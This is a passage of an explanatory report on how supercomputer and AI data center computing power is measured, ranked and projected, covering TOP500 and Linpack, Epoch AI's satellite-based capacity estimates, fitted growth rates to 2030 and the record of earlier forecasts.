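# Projecting the performance of the largest supercomputers, and what it means for AI training and cyber operations

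## What makes a computer the most powerful in the world?

A supercomputer is a computer that does far more arithmetic per second than the ordinary machines of its time, usually by splitting one problem across thousands of processors. For decades the largest belonged to governments and universities, which used them for physics, climate and weapons simulations. Companies now also build very large ones to train and run AI models. The speed of the largest supercomputers has grown roughly exponentially for decades, so forecasters extend the trend to estimate what machines will exist in a few years. These speeds matter mainly because they affect what a machine's owner can do, such as train a bigger AI model, break a code, attack or defend a network, or simulate a nuclear weapon.

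Which computer is the most powerful depends on what is measured. In November 2026, LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, China, ranked first in the TOP500, the best-known ranking of supercomputers. A ranking of AI data centers by electrical power put a site in Indiana first, while a ranking of the same data centers by computing capacity put one in Tennessee first.

### Work, speed and precision

Computing work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Floating-point is the computer's version of scientific notation, a string of digits plus an exponent that places the decimal point. Harder operations count as several FLOP. Under the convention in Netlib's *Terms*, a slide from an archive of mathematical software, a division or a square root counts as 4 FLOP and a logarithm as 8.

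FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a computer's speed, while FLOP counts the operations it performs. A computer that sustains 10^18 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP, and one ten times slower takes ten days to do the same. People often write "flops" for both, so it's worth checking which one they mean. The usual prefixes are tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18) and zetta (10^21). An exascale machine reaches 10^18 FLOP/s.

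Speed also depends on precision, the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compare it to writing a sum of money as $15,228,349,053.84 or as $15 billion. The long form is more exact but takes more memory and effort to work with. Scientific simulations mostly use 64 bits because small rounding errors can pile up over billions of steps. AI models can use much rougher numbers. According to Pilz and colleagues, developers trained them mainly at 32 bits until the 2010s and moved to 16 bits late in that decade. Most of the largest training runs now use 8 bits, according to *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI's account of how it collects data on AI computing.

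Chips run much faster on lower-precision numbers, partly because designers have added circuits that only multiply matrices (grids of numbers) at low precision. The technical note *peak FLOPS* gives figures for the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Its general-purpose circuits reach 66.9 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, while its matrix circuits reach 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The speed quoted for the same chip can therefore differ by a factor of about thirty, so a speed is hard to interpret unless the precision is stated.

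### Peak speed and measured speed

Those H100 figures are peak speeds, which are calculated rather than measured. A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it can complete in one tick of its clock, multiplied by the ticks per second. The H100 has 528 matrix circuits, each of which does 512 multiplications and 512 additions per tick at 16 bits, so the whole chip does 540,672 FLOP per tick. At 1.83 billion ticks per second, that is 989 trillion FLOP/s. The peak speed of a whole machine is the sum of the peaks of its parts. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a brain simulation that ran on LineShine, reports that the machine has 22,680 nodes (separate computers wired together), each with a 64-bit peak of about 120.6 trillion FLOP/s. Multiplying the two gives a total of 2.735 exaflop/s.

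TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the theoretical peak as a sort of "speed of light" for a given computer, a rate that no program will exceed. Real programs fall short of it because processors spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Utilization is the share of the peak that a workload achieves.

A computer's peak speed depends on how it is calculated. Chip makers often advertise a figure "with sparsity", which is twice the ordinary one. It assumes that two of every four numbers are zero and the chip can skip them, which isn't the case for most AI work. The TOP500 also lets whoever submits a machine calculate its peak speed. According to *peak FLOPS*, the manufacturer HPE used to base this calculation on a chip's guaranteed clock speed, even though the chip could run faster. That lowered the theoretical peak and made the measured result look closer to it.

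### The TOP500 and its Linpack test

The TOP500 list ranks computers by their measured speed on a single test, Linpack. Its compilers drew up the first list in 1993 for a small meeting in Mannheim, Germany, with no plan for a series. They made another later that year, found the comparison between the two valuable, and have published a new edition every June and November since. Linpack started as an appendix to a 1979 software manual, with timings for 23 computers so that users could estimate how long their own problems would take.

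The test is to solve a dense system of *n* linear equations with *n* unknowns, where practically every unknown appears in every equation. The computer uses the elimination method taught in school, subtracting multiples of one equation from the others to remove one unknown after another. It reorders the equations along the way to keep rounding errors small. This method takes (2/3)*n*³ operations, plus a remainder that is negligible when *n* is large. The score is the number of operations divided by the time taken. For ten million equations, the count is about 6.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take LineShine around five minutes at its measured speed. The coefficients alone would fill 800 terabytes of memory.

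Owners may choose *n* and tune the software as they like, but TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires all the arithmetic to be 64-bit. This rules out computing a rough answer at low precision and then refining it. The benchmark also prohibits methods that need fewer operations, because a machine using one would finish sooner and still be credited with the full (2/3)*n*³ operations.

TOP500 (2026) published its 68th edition on November 16, 2026, with the top ten unchanged since June. LineShine led with 2.198 exaflop/s. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, came second with 1.809. The table below compares these scores with the theoretical peak TOP500 (2026) lists for each machine and with the results it reported in June for two other tests, HPCG and HPL-MxP. HPCG imitates applications that spend most of their time moving data. HPL-MxP solves linear equations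 too, but permits lower precision for much of the work.

| Machine | Theoretical peak, 64-bit (exaflop/s) | Linpack (exaflop/s) | Linpack as share of peak | HPCG (exaflop/s) | HPL-MxP (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.736 | 2.198 | 80% | 0.0220 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan (US) | 2.821 | 1.809 | 64% | 0.0174 | 16.7 |
| Frontier (US) | 2.056 | 1.353 | 66% | 0.0141 | 11.4 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.980 | 1.012 | 51% | 0.0056 | 11.6 |

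El Capitan has a higher theoretical peak than LineShine, and it is more than twice as fast when lower precision is allowed. LineShine has only general-purpose processors, without the accelerator chips that make El Capitan fast at lower-precision arithmetic. LineShine wins on Linpack because it achieves a larger share of its peak speed. It also wins on HPCG, but at less than 1% of its peak. This is a good reason not to treat the 80% reached on Linpack as typical of real work, since dense linear equations are among the most regular problems computers solve. TOP500 acknowledges that no single number can reflect a system's overall performance.

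### What counts for AI

AI developers use computers for training and inference. Training builds a model by running through a huge body of text or other data and repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training compute is the total FLOP used to build a model, and inference compute is the FLOP used when people run it afterwards.

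Peak FLOP/s is a reasonable guide to how well a machine can train AI models, with some caveats from Pilz and colleagues. Slow connections between the chips reduce utilization, although an owner can usually fix that for 10–20% of the machine's cost. Software also affects performance, and they cite the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, which judged AMD's MI300X chip less useful for large-scale training than the H100 despite its higher theoretical speed.

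Peak FLOP/s is a poor measure of inference performance, because the speed of generating text often depends more on how fast a chip can read the model's weights from memory than on how fast it can multiply them. Nvidia's H20 has a seventh of the H100's peak FLOP/s, but its memory is fast, and it performs about as well on some inference workloads.

Because AI data centers contain many kinds of chips, Epoch AI converts their capacity into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). It adds up the chips' peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, and divides by the 1,979 trillion FLOP/s of one H100. A site with 1,112,000 H100e therefore has an 8-bit peak of about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 2.2 zettaflop/s. This does not make the site a thousand times faster than LineShine, because LineShine's 2.198 exaflop/s is a measured 64-bit speed, not an 8-bit peak.

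### Measuring data centers from outside

Companies rarely publish such totals, so Epoch AI works most of them out. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. From above, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse with rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most informative, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat.

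The researchers first count the cooling units and their fans, then estimate the cooling capacity using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. They divide this capacity by an allowance for other heat sources to get the IT power, which is the electrical power available to the computing hardware alone. They then calculate the number of chips, and hence the H100e, from the IT power, the type of chip and the power that each chip's server needs. When they don't know the chip type, they infer it from what the owner is known to have bought.

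The researchers check their estimates against permits and company statements. Diesel generators need air-quality permits, which often show how much backup power a site has. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling capacity, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

Counting cooling equipment doesn't always give a good estimate of a site's power. It once produced an absurd figure of 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building in Wisconsin, because the researchers had mistaken one kind of cooler for another. Some sites have no visible cooling equipment to count, including New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon runs chips for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) instead assumes that a building there starts work about five months after its roof is complete,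 with adjustments for what the generators look like. In October 2025, an executive said that about 500,000 chips were already running, which was consistent with the paper's account of the first seven buildings.

Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figure for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. It also estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the missing capacity is probably at smaller sites, which are harder to find.

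Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first on November 6, with about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, was second with about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third with about 824 MW. By comparison, LineShine drew 42 MW while running Linpack.

### Why the rankings disagree

None of these data centers appears in the TOP500's top ten. Entry is voluntary, and according to Pilz and colleagues, a company may stay out because running Linpack ties up engineers and an expensive machine that could be earning money, and because the result shows competitors how much hardware the company has. Secrecy also affects public machines, such as LineShine, which was on no list until it appeared at number one in June 2026. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers*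 (Shilov, 2026) reports that new hardware is now going to AI data centers, so their omission from the list matters more than it used to.

Even if every company submitted results, the list's order would be a poor guide to AI performance, because Linpack measures 64-bit arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with two machines ranked close together. Eagle, a Microsoft system with H100 chips, scores 5.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s on Linpack, about 1.3 times the 4.4 × 10^17 of Japan's Fugaku, which has no AI chips. At 8 bits, Eagle's peak speed is 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, almost seven times Fugaku's 4.3 × 10^18.

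Eagle ranks seventh in the TOP500, but its 8-bit peak of roughly 14,700 H100e is little more than 1% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in early November.

The ranking of data centers depends on the measure used. The power and capacity figures below come from Epoch AI's November data, before a later update, and the last column shows their ratio.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
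|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle ranks first by power but third by capacity. Epoch AI believes it runs Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than the newer Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. Power is easier to judge from satellite images, but capacity is a better measure of what a site can train.

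The order at the top is also uncertain. New Carlisle's lead in power on November 6 was about 10%, well within the error margin, so that ranking did not settle which site was larger. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e, which put it first on both measures. The newsletter article *Data Centers 2026* notes that SemiAnalysis ranked New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch AI had it as the first site to reach a gigawatt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not publish it, so outsiders can't easily trace the difference.

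Finally, a data center may not be a single computer. A machine has to work on a single problem to earn a Linpack score, but Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km) and share an owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. The owner may split the chips among several customers or use most of them for inference, so Epoch AI warns that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster. One training run can also span several campuses, though this is still uncommon and developers have demonstrated it only below the largest scale.

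## How is future peak performance projected from past growth?

Most projections assume that the record will keep growing by the same factor every year. Forecasters estimate that factor from past machines and apply it to the latest one. If the record is now P₀ and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it will be

P(t) = P₀ × g^t

If the annual growth factor g is 2, a record of 1 exaflop/s becomes 8 exaflop/s after three years. The hard part is choosing g, which depends on which machines a forecaster counts, how they measure speed and how far back they look.

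### Fitting a line to the records

To estimate g, forecasters take logarithms, which turns the equation above into

log₁₀ P(t) = log₁₀ P₀ + t × log₁₀ g

This describes a straight line with a slope of log₁₀ g. To estimate g, a forecaster takes the base-10 logarithm of each past record, fits a straight line to the results, and raises 10 to the power of the line's slope. Forecasters usually choose the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points.

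In June 2026, Epoch AI did this for the largest AI data center. It went through its database in date order and kept only the sites that were the largest in the world at the time, starting with August 2024, when the AI investment boom began to produce finished data centers. These are the records it found:

| Date | Largest site | Capacity (H100e) | log₁₀ of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 11, 2024 | Papillion (Google) | 80,000 | 4.90 |
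| Sep 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 | 5.00 |
| Feb 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 5.30 |
| Jun 23, 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon) | 300,000 | 5.48 |
| Oct 14, 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 370,000 | 5.57 |
| Dec 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 5.67 |
| Feb 27, 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 490,000 | 5.69 |
| Mar 23, 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 5.84 |
| May 28, 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | 5.88 |

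The best-fitting line through these points rises by 0.515 a year, and 10^0.515 is about 3.3. The largest data center has therefore grown about 3.3-fold a year. (Epoch AI mentions ten past records but lists nine in its published data. The nine are enough to reproduce its result.)

It's often easier to think about a doubling time, the time T at which g^T = 2. Solving for T gives

T = log 2 / log g

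For g = 3.3, this is 0.58 years, or seven months.

The slope is an exponent, so a small error in it causes an error in the projection that grows quickly over time. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) includes a fit of this kind for chess computers, with a slope of 0.14 (growth of 1.38× a year) and a standard error of 0.01. Over a decade, a slope of 0.13 to 0.15 would mean 20-fold to 32-fold growth.

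### Three growth rates

Other estimates of g are lower than 3.3, mostly because they cover different machines and longer periods.

| What is growing | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest TOP500 machine (64-bit, measured) | 1994–2023 | 1.45× | 22 months |
| Leading AI supercomputers (16-bit, peak) | 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Largest AI data center (8-bit, peak) | since Aug 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |

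The TOP500 figure comes from Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024), who found in *Green HPC* that Linpack performance doubled every 1.87 years on average. Pilz and colleagues convert this to 1.45× a year and apply that rate to the top machine.

However, the top machine's performance has grown faster than 1.45× a year over the whole history of the list. The number one system scored 59.7 gigaflop/s in 1993, and LineShine scored 2.198 exaflop/s in June 2026, about 37 million times as much, which is growth of 1.70× a year. At 1.45× a year, the record would have grown only about 210,000-fold. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) fitted a line to the number one systems from 1993 to 2014 and got 1.89× a year.

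The lower figure, 1.45× a year, fits the last decade. The top score rose 65-fold from 33.9 petaflop/s in 2015 to LineShine's score 11 years later, which is growth of 1.46× a year. So 1.45× describes the TOP500's recent pace better than its long-run average. At that rate, the top score would grow from LineShine's to about 10 exaflop/s in June 2030, and a zettascale machine would arrive at the end of 2042. At 1.70× a year, it would arrive about five years sooner.

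Strohmaier and colleagues attribute much of the slowdown to slower growth in the number of processors per machine. In new systems without accelerator chips, they found that performance per processor grew at a steady 1.45× a year (coincidentally the same number as above). The number of processors grew 1.29× a year until 2008 and only 1.07× a year afterwards. Growth factors multiply, so total performance growth fell from about 1.87× to 1.55× a year. Over 11 years, performance would increase roughly a thousandfold at the earlier rate but only a hundredfold at the later one.

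Measured growth also depends on the test. Benhari and colleagues report that between November 2018 and November 2022, the top score rose 7.7-fold on Linpack, 5.5-fold on HPCG, and only 3.3-fold on a test that searches a large network of connected points. Linpack may therefore overstate growth for work that moves a lot of data. However, Strohmaier and colleagues found that the speeds of real scientific programs that won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual supercomputing award, grew 1.85× a year up to 2014. The top Linpack scores grew only slightly faster, although the prize-winning programs ran at only about half the speed.

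Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC*, project that the mean Linpack score on the TOP500 will reach about 130 petaflop/s in 2030. They assume that growth will keep following Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. LineShine is already 17 times faster than this projected mean, so the figure can't be used to estimate the performance of the largest machine.

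### Growth of AI supercomputers

The TOP500 misses most AI supercomputers, so Pilz and colleagues built their own dataset. They ran web searches covering 2019 to early 2025 in 12-day windows, used a language model to extract machine names and chip counts, and checked each candidate by hand. They also drew on the TOP500 and records of the machines that developers used to train well-known models.

The growth estimate is based on the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between January 2019 and March 2025. All comparisons use peak 16-bit speed, because a switch to lower precision would otherwise have looked like hardware growth. The fitted growth rate was 2.5× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4× to 2.7×.

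About half of this growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from using more chips and half from using faster ones. The number of chips per machine and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6× a year, and 1.6 × 1.6 is about 2.5. The split was similar between Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, and xAI's Colossus (labeled Colossus 1 in the report's earlier figures), which led in March 2025. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, and each was 7.9 times as fast, so its peak performance was 57 times as high.

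A 57-fold rise between January 2019 and March 2025 is only 1.9× a year, well below the fitted 2.5×. The rates differ because Summit, which was unusually large for its time, started operating before 2019 and so isn't one of the 57 machines. Pilz and colleagues found several machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, but couldn't tell whether these were outliers or whether their search had missed other large machines from those years. Fitting the ten leading machines reduces the effect of any one exceptional system, but it doesn't measure quite the same thing as the growth of the record.

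The dataset also covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Its coverage of the largest machines is probably better, since it has a match for about half of the 25 largest training runs. Missing machines could still shift the growth rate beyond its narrow confidence interval.

Pilz and colleagues give two reasons why the performance of AI supercomputers grew faster than that of the TOP500. Chip designers could speed up AI work more than general computing because AI work consists largely of parallel matrix operations. Companies also increased their spending much faster than governments did. Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion, compared with about $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines. Performance grew 2.7× a year for the leading company machines and 1.9× for the leading public ones.

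This helps explain the gap between 2.5× and Epoch AI's 3.3×. When Pilz and colleagues counted only company machines, and used the fastest speed each offered at 32, 16 or 8 bits, they found growth of 3.0× a year. The rest of the gap could come from the different periods or from noise in the estimates.

### The projection to 2030

To project future machines, Pilz and colleagues started from Colossus and applied their growth rates, including separate rates for power (2.0× a year) and hardware cost (1.9× a year). They rounded the results:

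| Date | Peak speed (16-bit FLOP/s) | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 1.98 × 10^20 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 | 5 × 10^20 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
| June 2027 | 1 × 10^21 | 500,000 | 1 GW | $25 billion |
| June 2028 | 3 × 10^21 | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2029 | 8 × 10^21 | 1.3 million | 5 GW | $100 billion |
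| June 2030 | 2 × 10^22 | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

The power figures include cooling and other overhead, so they aren't directly comparable to the IT power figures for today's data centers. For machines with no published figure, Pilz and colleagues multiplied the chips' rated power by the number of chips, then by 2.03 to account for the other computing equipment, and then by an allowance for cooling and power conversion (1.10 in 2025). The costs cover the hardware but not the building, and they think their estimates for existing machines could be off by a factor of three in either direction.

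The projection assumes that companies will buy faster chips as well as more of them. Dividing one column by another shows that each chip in the 2030 machine would be about ten times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit precision. Each would need 4.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, compared with 1.5 kilowatts at Colossus. The hardware cost per chip would rise from $35,000 to $100,000.

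The projection also assumes that someone will spend $200 billion on hardware for a single machine. This is a much stronger assumption than continued progress in chip design, because the growth from 2019 to 2025 depended on companies nearly doubling their spending on the leading machine every year. Pilz and colleagues consider the money and the chips plausible, but expect difficulty finding 9 GW of power at one site. They describe their method as simplistic and suitable only for rough estimates.

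### How much the growth rate matters

If each of the three growth rates is applied to the same starting machine, Colossus, the projected peak speed in June 2030 is 1.98 × 10^20 × g^5.25, where g is the annual growth factor and 5.25 is the number of years from March 2025 to June 2030.

| Growth per year | Peak in June 2030 (16-bit FLOP/s) | Equivalent number of H100s | Date of reaching 10^22 FLOP/s |
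|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45× | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.4 million | late 2035 |
| 2.5× | 2.4 × 10^22 | 25 million | mid-2029 |
| 3.3× | 1.0 × 10^23 | 106 million | mid-2028 |

The middle result is a little higher than the 2 × 10^22 in the previous table because that table's figures match five years of growth rather than 5.25.

The highest result is 75 times the lowest. Even raising the growth rate from 2.5× to 3.3× makes the projected 2030 machine more than four times as fast. The 90% confidence interval around the 2.5× estimate, from 2.4× to 2.7×, gives 2.0 × 10^22 to 3.6 × 10^22, a range of less than a factor of two. That interval understates the uncertainty about 2030 because it reflects only the statistical error within one dataset, which is much smaller than the disagreement between datasets.

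When growth is fast, the assumed growth rate affects the projected date of reaching a given speed less than it affects the projected speed on a given date. The 2.5× and 3.3× trends reach 10^22 FLOP/s only about a year apart. The choice between them may not matter much for predicting whether a machine of a given size will exist around the end of the decade, but using 1.45× instead of either would matter.

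The projection also depends on which machine it starts from. Colossus had eight times the peak speed of the machine that led in June 2024, a Meta system with 2.43 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Starting from Meta's machine and growing 2.5× a year gives about 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s in June 2030, a quarter of the result from Colossus. A machine that sets a record by a large margin may be above the trend, and projecting from it would then overstate future performance. Epoch AI avoids this by starting from the fitted trend line instead of the latest machine.

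### Error ranges

Epoch AI draws a 90% prediction interval around its line. This is the range that should contain a new record 90% of the time, provided that the trend continues and new records scatter around it as the old ones did. On the logarithmic scale, the interval extends above and below the line by

k × s × √(1 + 1/n + (t − m)²/S)

Here s is the typical distance of the past records from the line, n is the number of records, m is their average date, and S is the sum of the squared differences between their dates and m. The multiplier k depends on n and the chosen probability. For nine records and a 90% probability, k is about 1.9.

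Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the scatter of the new record around the line, 1/n for uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty about its slope. The last term grows as t moves away from the existing data, so the interval is wider for dates further in the future.

The past records lie close to the line, at a typical distance s of 0.053 on the logarithmic scale, or about 13%. For October 1, 2027, the line gives 3.9 million H100e. The formula puts each end of the interval 0.156 from the line on the logarithmic scale, a factor of 1.43, so the interval runs from 2.7 million to 5.5 million H100e.

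The formula doesn't account for errors in the records, which are estimates, many of them from satellite images. Epoch AI thinks that its capacity figure for a record site is within a factor of 1.3 of the truth 80% of the time, and that its date is within three months. For other sites it allows a factor of 1.5 and six months. Errors of this size could change which sites hold the records as well as their capacities, since an overestimated site can displace the real leader.

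To see how much this matters, Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations. Each one randomly altered the capacities and dates, reselected the record holders and fitted a new line. The growth rates ranged from 2.3× a year at the 5th percentile to 5.1× at the 95th. The standard regression formula, applied to the nine unaltered records, gives a much narrower range of 2.9× to 3.7×.

Epoch AI describes the wider range as illustrative, not as a true confidence interval. It still shows the risk of fitting a trend to less than two years of data. After two years, capacity would be about 5 times larger at 2.3× annual growth and 26 times larger at 5.1×.

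None of these ranges allows for a real change in the trend, which would be hard to spot with so few records because a single site can make growth appear to slow down or recover. The record grew at a rate of 4.6× a year from August 2024 to June 2025, but only 2.7× a year from then until May 2026. Extending the second period to July 2026, when Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100e, raises its rate to 3.6× a year.

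### Counting sites under construction

Forecasters can also project the record for the next year or two from the data centers that companies are already building. Large data centers take long enough to build that many of those due to open by 2028 were already visible in 2026. Epoch AI estimates their planned capacity and opening dates from the same kinds of evidence it uses for finished sites.

In June 2026, the two methods gave quite different results. The table compares the largest site Epoch AI expected on each date with the value on its trend line, in millions of H100e.

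| Date | Largest expected site | Capacity of that site | Trend line | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 1, 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7–1.1 |
| Oct 1, 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.7–5.5 |
| Nov 15, 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.1–6.4 |
| Jan 1, 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 | 5.2 | 3.6–7.6 |

According to the site count, the record would barely grow between July 2026 and October 2027, whereas on the trend line it would more than quadruple. The expected record falls below the prediction interval around December 2026 and stays there until Cedar Rapids opens in November 2027. Epoch AI describes this as a pause followed by a return to the trend, although the 2028 figure is still near the bottom of the interval.

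A pause like this isn't surprising, because only a handful of projects are large enough to set a new record. The record therefore rises in steps that depend on a few construction schedules, and a smooth trend line will miss them.

Counting sites can underestimate future performance if researchers miss a site, or if an owner expands one or installs better chips than expected. Researchers are more likely to miss sites outside the United States, where they have looked less thoroughly. Construction delays would make the estimate too high, and Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early openings.

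Plans and estimates also change. In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the 2026 capacity of Colossus 2 at 1.4 million H100e. The June 2026 estimate was 1.1 million, but by the end of November it had risen to 1.475 million, slightly above the trend line.

The site count probably deserves more weight than the trend through early 2028, because it is based on specific buildings. It implies that the record will grow from 1.1 million H100e in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, or 2.2× a year. This is closer to the 2.5× that Pilz and colleagues found than to Epoch AI's 3.3× trend. Epoch AI also reviewed every known site that might take the record and concluded that growth through 2028 is unlikely to exceed its trend.

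Counting data center sites doesn't work for 2030, because companies haven't started building many of the data centers that will matter by then and may not have decided to build them. A projection for 2030 therefore has to rely on a growth rate and on the assumption that companies will keep increasing their spending.

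## How accurate have earlier projections been?

Forecasters have been extrapolating the growth of the TOP500 for decades, so some of their predictions can now be checked. The best known is the date of the first exascale machine. *Recent Technology Trends in High-Performance Computing* (Konyukhov and Moskovsky, 2025) reports that trend lines from 2007 and 2008 put it at 2018. Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, reached exascale in 2022, four years later than projected.

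The speed forecast for 2018 was about five times too high. The fastest machine that year was Summit, a 200-petaflop/s system according to *Supercomputing Is Heading Toward an Existential Crisis* (Feldman, 2018), an article on TOP500's website.

The error in the growth rate was much smaller. The first petaflop/s machine, Roadrunner, topped the list in June 2008. A thousandfold increase from there would have taken about 11 years at the growth rate of the previous 15 years (1.87× a year), but it took 14 (1.64× a year).

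The forecast also looks more accurate if lower-precision arithmetic counts. Feldman notes that Summit used it to run an "exascale" application in 2018, so anyone who had predicted an exascale machine without specifying a precision could have claimed to be on time.

### Where the TOP500 curves bent

The slowdown began at the bottom of the list. The Next Platform (2019), a supercomputing news site, dates it to June 2008, when the last-placed system came in slightly below its usual exponential curve. The combined performance of all 500 systems began to slow in June 2013. The number one system slowed too, but the change is harder to see because its curve rises in large jumps. Strohmaier and colleagues calculate that the last-placed system's performance grew 1.91× a year before 2008 and 1.55× a year afterwards.

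Growth in supercomputer performance stayed slow long after the economy had recovered from the recession that began in 2007, so the recession can't be the main cause of the slowdown, although some people first blamed it.

Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's compilers, blames the end of Dennard scaling, which had let chipmakers raise a processor's clock speed as its transistors shrank, without using more power. Dennard scaling broke down between 2005 and 2007, when transistors became so small that leaking current made chips overheat. Chipmakers responded by putting more cores (separate processing units) on each chip. Doubling the clock speed reliably doubles a program's speed, but doubling the number of cores usually gives a smaller speedup because most programs can't be divided perfectly among them.

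The timing fits the 2008 bend well, and Strohmaier offers an explanation for the five-year lag. The bottom of the list consists mostly of commercial systems, whose buyers care a lot about performance per dollar. When new machines became worse value, they bought smaller ones or none at all. Government laboratories, which dominate the total, have fairly stable annual budgets and could save for an extra year or two to buy a bigger machine. This hid the problem until about 2013. Accelerator chips probably also helped hide it, according to The Next Platform, but switching to them boosts performance only once.

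The list's performance growth slowed in 2008 because the number of processors began growing more slowly, as the previous section described. The end of Dennard scaling does not easily explain this, since it should have slowed growth in performance per processor instead. Strohmaier and colleagues found that extra cores made up for the stagnant speed of each core, at least on Linpack.

Strohmaier's explanation still works if the end of Dennard scaling made large machines more expensive to power. That is an inference, but some evidence supports it. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) reports that the highest power draw on the list rose from about 2 MW in 2007 to 17.8 MW in 2017. Money spent on electricity can't be spent on hardware, and an owner who reaches the limit of a building's power supply has to build a new facility or wait for more efficient chips. Feldman, however, thought the slowdown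 had no definitive cause.

Budgets probably mattered a great deal. After 2019, AI companies and governments faced the same physical limits and could use similar chips, but the companies increased their spending faster, so their leading machines grew faster.

### Slower replacement

Owners also started keeping their machines for longer. Until about 2012, an average of 190 of the 500 systems were new on each list, according to Strohmaier and colleagues. With two lists a year, that means a typical machine stayed on the list for about 1.3 years. Konyukhov and Moskovsky report that the number of new systems had fallen to 40 to 50 by the end of the 2010s, which implies a stay of five or six years.

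The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, which TOP500 called a historic low. At that rate, replacing the whole list would take more than nine years. Shilov links the low number to AI data centers buying up new hardware. If that's right, the latest figure reflects where money is being spent more than a problem with computer technology.

Slow replacement is partly a result of the other causes, since operators have less reason to replace a machine when the new one is only modestly better. It further slows growth in the list's performance, because old machines stay in the total and fewer new ones raise the entry level.

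Growth seems to have slowed further after 2013. Konyukhov and Moskovsky found that from June 2013 to June 2024, the median Linpack score rose 33-fold among machines with more than a quarter of the leader's speed and 24-fold among those with less than a twentieth. In 2015, Strohmaier and colleagues had extrapolated the slower post-2008 trend to a hundredfold increase over 11 years. That forecast would have been too optimistic if applied to this later period, even though it allowed for the earlier slowdown.

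### Zettascale by 2035

Feldman also describes a forecast whose target date hasn't arrived. In 2018, ten researchers associated with China's National University of Defense Technology used the performance curve of the number one system to predict a zettascale machine in 2035. They defined zettascale as a 64-bit peak of 10^21 FLOP/s and expected the machine to draw 100 MW.

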